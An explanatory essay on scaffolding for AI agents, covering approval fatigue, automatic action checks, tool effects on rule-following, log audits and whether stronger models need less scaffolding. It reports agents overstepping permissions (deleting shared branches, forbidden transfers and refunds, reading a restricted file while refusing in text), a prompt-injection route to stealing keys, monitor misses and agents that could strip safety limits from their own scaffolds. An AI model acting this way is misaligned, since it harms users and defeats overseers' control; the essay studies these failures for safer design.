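The shop might send refunds above $200 to an employee for approval. This guarantees that someone approves each of those refunds, but the protection depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

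Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

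Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had nothing at stake, so an engineer working on a live system would probably catch more. But the drop over a session fits what other studies have found about repeated approvals.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in those projects fell. The agents received updates during the study, so better code may explain some of the extra approvals, but the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

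Developers who review their agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%).

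The way agents ask for approval can weaken users' control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than growing trust.

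People can be more critical when they have something clear to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, although this may be partly because plans are wrong more often than single commands. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. The shop could show its employee "Refund $260 for order 1187; the damaged item cost $80" instead of the raw call.

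### Whether the agent does what people meant

A $25 refund to the original card is well formed and within every limit, but it is still the wrong action if the customer wanted a new lamp.

Mistakes that agents make within their permissions bother developers more than forbidden actions do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions.

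Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's records in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command was valid, and the agent had access to the server.

The automatic check is meant to catch such cases by comparing each action with what the user asked for. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and it missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

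A stricter check also blocks more ordinary actions. The quick first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reviews whatever the first one flags, cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%. The check makes an agent more likely to do what its user meant but can't guarantee it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

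### Do tools make a model easier to control?

Besides making a model more controllable, tools bring danger, as the deleted database at Replit showed. If a chatbot without tools misreads the refund policy, it writes a wrong sentence but doesn't move any money.

The `refund` tool both restricts the model and gives it new powers. Its amount field rules out answers such as "about thirty dollars", so the payment software can act on the call. The agent can then settle a customer's complaint, but it can also refund the kettle by mistake. A sandbox without network access would prevent that mistake but also make refunds impossible. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and network access breaks the isolation.

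Tools may also affect how well a model keeps to its rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same 250 requests and rules with and without a money-transfer tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get under the limit. No request told the model to break a rule. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, or tried to, when it had the tool.

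| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama's written replies never broke the rules. When asked to move $2,000, for example, it replied that the sum was over the limit. In the results, Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, although the abstract describes both models as fully compliant in text. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% with or without the tool.

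The comparison isn't fully equivalent, because a model without tools can break a rule only in words. Still, Llama went from stating the limit correctly to ignoring it on most plain requests, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand the rule. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also concludes that safe behaviour in text does not carry over to tool calls. It tested models with neutral instructions, with instructions to check that each action was authorised, and with encouragement to use tools, so the results could show whether a missing safety instruction was to blame.

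Both models in the transfer experiment are old and open-weight, and the requests were designed to put pressure on a single rule. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke far fewer rules in customer service, so current models would probably do better. The experiment shows that adding a tool can weaken rule-following, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Tools can also make a model too cautious. In the test by Paturi and colleagues, an unneeded tool stopped several models from answering easy questions.

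### Logs and independent tests

An operator who counts only completed violations can miss the attempts that the software blocked. In the transfer experiment, when the software blocked forbidden transfers, Llama attempted one in 82% of the requests that needed arithmetic. A count of completed transfers would have included none of these attempts. When the software allowed them, 41% of the runs ended in a forbidden transfer. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this gap to blocking, but the software blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41% figure, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

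An operator who logs every call, with its arguments and result, can count attempted calls. The logs can also show when an agent's actions don't match what it writes. In one run described in *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), the agent refused the request in its final message, but the log showed that it had already read a restricted file without the required approval.

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited the logs of 1,980 published τ-bench runs by agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for broken rules. The violations included 46 flight cancellations and 39 returns that the written policy forbade. Logs can also cause errors in an audit. Most τ-bench runs reuse the identifiers that link a tool call to its result, so an earlier version of the audit matched some actions to the wrong results.

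Tests that look only at the outcome can miss policy violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered a customer a cancellation and a $100 certificate, neither of which the policy allowed. The conversation ended before the agent processed either, so the database looked correct and the run received full marks.

Independent tests can look for specific mistakes instead. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents refunded more than the customer had paid, cancelled something the customer hadn't asked to cancel, or opened an account for someone who gave only a name. They didn't count refusals required by the policy as failures. The shop could run the first check on every refund in its log. It would catch a $100 refund on the $85 order, but not a refund for the kettle. Catching that would require comparing the refund with the price of the broken item.

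Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, while 63% required approval or warnings before risky ones. The developers were also asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and more than half of their answers were about firm limits, visible actions or ways to undo them. Being able to undo an action matters because a log shows an error only after it has happened. Tests and checkpoints can help an agent repair its own files, but a shop may never recover a refund it has paid. If the shop holds each refund for a day before sending it, an employee who finds the wrong amount in the log can still cancel it.

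## Whether better models need less scaffolding

The shop's $200 limit on refunds is worth having whichever model runs the agent. Other parts of a scaffold exist only because some model did a job badly, and a developer can delete them once a newer model does that job well. If most parts are like this, scaffolds should shrink as models improve, and the choice of scaffold should matter less.

### How a scaffold's job moves into the model

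If a coding agent often stops without running the project's tests, a developer can add a step to the scaffold that runs them before the agent can finish. Training can make that step unnecessary, even if nobody tells the model to run tests.

Reinforcement learning with tools does this by strengthening whatever led to success. Suppose the model runs the tests in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts but only 30% of the others. Then a third of its successful attempts include running the tests. If training makes the model imitate its successes, it will run the tests a third of the time in the next round, then half the time, then two-thirds, then 80%. Real training methods are more complicated, but they select in the same way. Eventually, the hand-written step only repeats what the model already does.

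Lambert gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. As its developers used more computing power for reinforcement learning, its scores and average number of steps per task rose in eight kinds of agent work. The model learned to work for longer through training, not from a prompt.

A skill learned in one scaffold can fit that scaffold too closely. Kimi K3's developers warn of this and trained the model in several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in at least two scaffolds for every kind of task. A model trained like this should score about the same in each of its training scaffolds, but that wouldn't show that it could do without one.

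Anthropic has described deleting a scaffolding step that a newer model no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so engineers made the scaffold reset the context. When they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this and the resets were "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on another Anthropic post, reports that a scaffold for building whole applications had organised the work into "sprints", which Anthropic removed once Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a long build coherent without them.

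*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a University of Washington page on agent design, reports that many changes that helped one model either did not help newer models or lowered their scores.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's (2019) short essay on the history of AI, *The Bitter Lesson*, has led many people to expect that better models will make most hand-written structure unnecessary. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes those programs. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving.

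One of Sutton's examples is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

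A scaffold that makes a model find the faulty file, then reproduce the bug, then write the fix contains a programmer's knowledge of how to repair software. Sutton's argument implies that such a procedure will help today's models and hold back later ones. It doesn't imply that the command line will disappear, because a command line contains no assumptions about how to fix bugs and lets the model use more computing power. A loop that runs for hundreds of steps also lets the model use more. Even the search in the chess programs was software that people wrote. So the lesson favours a small scaffold with general tools over a large one full of procedures, but it isn't a reason to remove the scaffold entirely.

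Sutton also acknowledges that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A company that needs an agent this year may benefit from giving it a procedure, even if next year's model makes that procedure useless.

### Evidence that the gap is closing

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which they group together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, excluding Anthropic's own scaffold.

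This comparison makes the narrowing look larger than it was. The 33.6% comes from a June 2024 run, before the improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that October. Without that score, the range is only 4.6 points. At the other end of the comparison, Opus 4 scored 73.2%, and the two higher scores are from Opus 4.5.

A better test uses one small scaffold, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent, with successive Claude models and compares it with the best richer scaffold in the survey, again excluding Anthropic's own scaffolds.

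| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best richer scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 points |

The gap shrinks at every step, though the last row exaggerates how much. With mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% at a medium reasoning setting, and using the lower score would make the gap 3.2 points. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% with Anthropic's own scaffold. The gap shrinks partly because stronger models leave a richer scaffold fewer failures to fix, but the share of failures it fixes has also fallen. The richer scaffold eliminated 22% of mini-SWE-agent's failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3% to 13% with Opus 4.5, depending on the reasoning setting.

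By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. No scaffold could raise those scores by more than a few points, so the benchmark can no longer show whether better models need less scaffolding.

More recently, Ramp, a business-software company, ran models both in scaffolds built by the models' developers and in a generic scaffold whose only tool was a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares Ramp's results for 13 models with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The table shows the three models whose results fell most in the generic scaffold and the three whose results fell least.

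| Model | Index | Developer's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 points |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 points |

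Across all 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses, and a trend at least this strong would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

Exceptions further weaken the evidence that stronger models need less scaffolding. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra's index score is twice GPT-6 Luna's, yet both lost 9.8 points. The two models that lost least are both from Anthropic, and the other four in the table show no clear trend. Two explanations therefore fit the results about equally well. Strong models may need less help, or OpenAI's models may depend more on their own scaffold than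 Anthropic's do. The second explanation is also uncertain, because GPT-5.5 lost only about one point in a generic scaffold in Arjmandi's experiment. The comparison does show that two of the strongest models available lost almost nothing when they had only a command line.

### Evidence that the gap persists

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the same expectation with a preregistered design and predictions. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 research questions from GAIA, 53 from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. In another, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh prompt. The most elaborate one gave the model separate roles as planner, actor and rater. Starace measured each model's elicitation gap as the difference between its scores in the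 best and worst of the three scaffolds.

| Model | Gap, Level 1 | Gap, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps. The three Claude models followed that order on the easier questions. But on the harder ones, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap, scoring 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

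The 28-point gap is probably overstated. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service crashed many Claude runs, mostly in the two structured scaffolds, and the table leaves those runs out. Counting them as failures reduces the gap for Opus on Level 2 to 14 points. The tools also differed, since the plain loop had no text editor and had an interactive web browser instead of the search tool in the other scaffolds. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so its low score in the plain loop may be due as much to the browser as to the missing plan.

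Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs, although the registered plan had it on. Models learn to use their private reasoning partly for planning, so a scaffold that makes Opus write out a plan may have restored some of the ability it lost with reasoning off. The gap might be smaller in normal use.

Extra structure could hurt the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got only 22.6% of the Level 1 questions right when it had to plan first and then execute, well below its score in the other two scaffolds. By contrast, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) argues that on short, self-contained problems extra structure mainly makes up for gaps in weaker models. It also argues that a well-designed scaffold helps stronger models with complex tasks, which fits the result for Opus on Level 2.

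Scaffolds also make a large difference for strong models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in the best scaffold on the public leaderboard, a gap of 18.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2% in the best alternative, a gap of 20.8 points. The gap for the older GPT-5 was 15.7 points, so there is no sign here that gaps narrow as models improve. But these figures are the extremes of a public leaderboard, where developers can tune a scaffold to tasks they have seen, and the range of scores tends to widen as more teams submit entries. Bulut's analysis of the same benchmark attributed only 8% of the variance to scaffolds.

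*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) compared a 49-line scaffold with Codex for two OpenAI models and with Claude Code for two GLM models. The 49-line scaffold had one command-line tool, whose output could be any length. The table shows average scores on five varied benchmarks, and its last column gives results in a scaffold that each model wrote for itself.

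| Model | 49-line scaffold | Codex or Claude Code | Scaffold the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker) | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (weaker) | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |

Codex added 8.3 points for the weaker OpenAI model and 3.9 for the stronger one. Claude Code instead added more for the stronger GLM model, 5.1 points compared with 1.2 for the weaker. Each of these figures is uncertain by about four points either way, so neither trend is well established.

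A strong model can still need a better scaffold. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves searching a large collection of documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% in the 49-line scaffold and 93% in Codex. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters, and the small scaffold passed all of them to the model. On 65 tasks, the next request then exceeded the model's input limit and the run crashed. With a scaffold that cut long outputs short, Sol solved 57 of those 65 tasks.

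Small scaffolds do well on bug fixing because a command line supplies nearly everything the task needs. A minimal scaffold hurts a strong model's performance more when the task needs something the scaffold leaves out.

### Parts that better models don't replace

| Part of the scaffold | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|
| Planning steps, reminders, context resets | The model does the job unprompted, and the developer can delete the part |
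| Output limits, compaction | The model needs them less often, but a single overflow can still end a run |
| Access to the web, files and databases | None, because a model can't deduce what they contain |
| Durable storage | None, because a model retains nothing between calls |
| Permissions and isolation | Fewer forbidden attempts, but the guarantee still comes from the software |

Guo and colleagues argue that training can't fix every weakness of an agent, since many failures come from how the scaffold presents results, which actions it offers or when it runs its checks. A model could learn to cope with a poor interface, but an engineer can often fix the interface sooner.

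Anthropic has tried to build a service around the lasting parts of the scaffolding. Its Managed Agents product separates the log of events, the loop that calls the model, and the sandbox where code runs. The loop can crash without losing any work, because a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The log also keeps what compaction removes from the context window, so the agent can retrieve a detail it needs later. Anthropic expects to change the loop as its models improve and has fixed only the interfaces between the parts.

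Better models can make some protections more necessary. In Anthropic's earlier design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the keys to other services. An attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read could have got it to look up those keys. Restricting what each key could do would have reduced the risk only if Claude couldn't do much harm with a restricted key. Anthropic judged that assumption unsafe as its models grew more capable, so it moved the keys to a place that code can't reach.

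Better models can also use more infrastructure. Anthropic first gave each agent one container because its earlier models couldn't keep track of several. Later models could, and the single container then limited them.

### Scaffolds that models write

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solvers and route planners. Models can also rewrite the whole scaffold, which makes it harder to tell whose ability a score reflects.

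Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, had nine models each edit a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did the tasks in every run. The scaffold began as a loop with a command line and a way to submit an answer. Each editing model could try its changes on 160 practice tasks, for up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The researchers then froze the scaffold and scored it on 448 other tasks.

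| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best edited scaffolds performed nearly as well as the three human-built ones, each of which was specialised for one kind of task. Search accounts for about four-fifths of Sol's overall gain. Sol wrote tools to search the web and fetch pages, and a filter to remove scripts and other clutter from the pages. So most of the improvement came from access to outside information, which no change in DeepSeek's weights could have supplied. The gains are larger than one would expect on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose scores had responded to better scaffolds in earlier runs.

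DeepSeek's weights stayed the same throughout, so the agent became more capable because of the editor's changes to the scaffold. ARC Prize's objection that a scaffold can contain its designer's intelligence applies here, although the designer was another model. The model doing the tasks still mattered. When GLM-5.2 edited scaffolds for three models, the final scores were 29.2 for a small Qwen model, 43.5 for DeepSeek and 48.4 for GLM-5.2 itself.

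In those runs, the models that did better in the starting scaffold gained less from a new one. The Qwen model started at 13.9 and gained 15.3 points, DeepSeek started at 29.7 and gained 13.8, and GLM-5.2 started at 38.0 and gained 10.4. With another editor, Qwen3.7-Max, the gains ranked in the same order. Each figure comes from a single run.

Huang and colleagues describe the edited scaffolds as transferable between models, but their editor started again for each model, so the experiment shows only that the method transfers. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) moved finished scaffolds to two models that the editors hadn't worked with, and the scaffolds kept only part of their gains. Some of what an editor writes therefore suits one model in particular. The same study found that models improve weak scaffolds far more than strong ones.

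In Xu's experiment, each model revised its own scaffold. It began with the 49-line version and went through five rounds of attempting 60 tasks, reading the full records and the graders' comments, and rewriting the code. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 ended about five points above the starting scaffold and level with Codex and Claude Code. Within two rounds, every model had added limits on output and running time and a way to shorten the history. Sol also added a review in a fresh conversation, so that the model wouldn't just repeat its earlier reasoning. Nearly all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, while more than half of GLM-5.3's came from tasks it had previously got wrong.

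Here it is reasonable to credit the model with the higher score, because no engineer designed the improvements. Sol closed the elicitation gap between 55.7% and 60.6% by itself. But it had the results of 300 graded tasks to learn from, so its score measures something different from a test that gives a model no chance to prepare. Programmers also already knew devices such as compaction well.

Writing a good scaffold is a separate skill from using one. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most from Codex but was the worst at writing its own scaffold, with which it lost 9.2 points. Its method of shortening the history could delete everything, including users' requests, except the instructions and the task description, and this made runs longer. Luna treated the extra steps as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000, and the share of runs that timed out rose from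 6% to 31%.

A check on each edit might have prevented this. Xu's procedure accepted any new version that ran. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepted a model's changes to its own scaffold only if scores didn't fall on either the tasks the model had learned from or a separate set. Scores rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. Xu also warns that an agent free to edit its scaffold might remove the safety restrictions written there. He kept his safeguards in software that the agents couldn't change.

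Rewritten scaffolds can also help train models. In *HELIX* (2026), variants of a scaffold produce the runs that train the next version of the model. The best variant solved 52 of 100 tasks, but 79 were solved by at least one variant. Some of that difference is due to chance over more attempts, but each additional success is still an example to train on. If the training works, the next model can solve some of those tasks in a plain scaffold, and testers will then attribute to the model a skill that its predecessor had only with the right scaffold.
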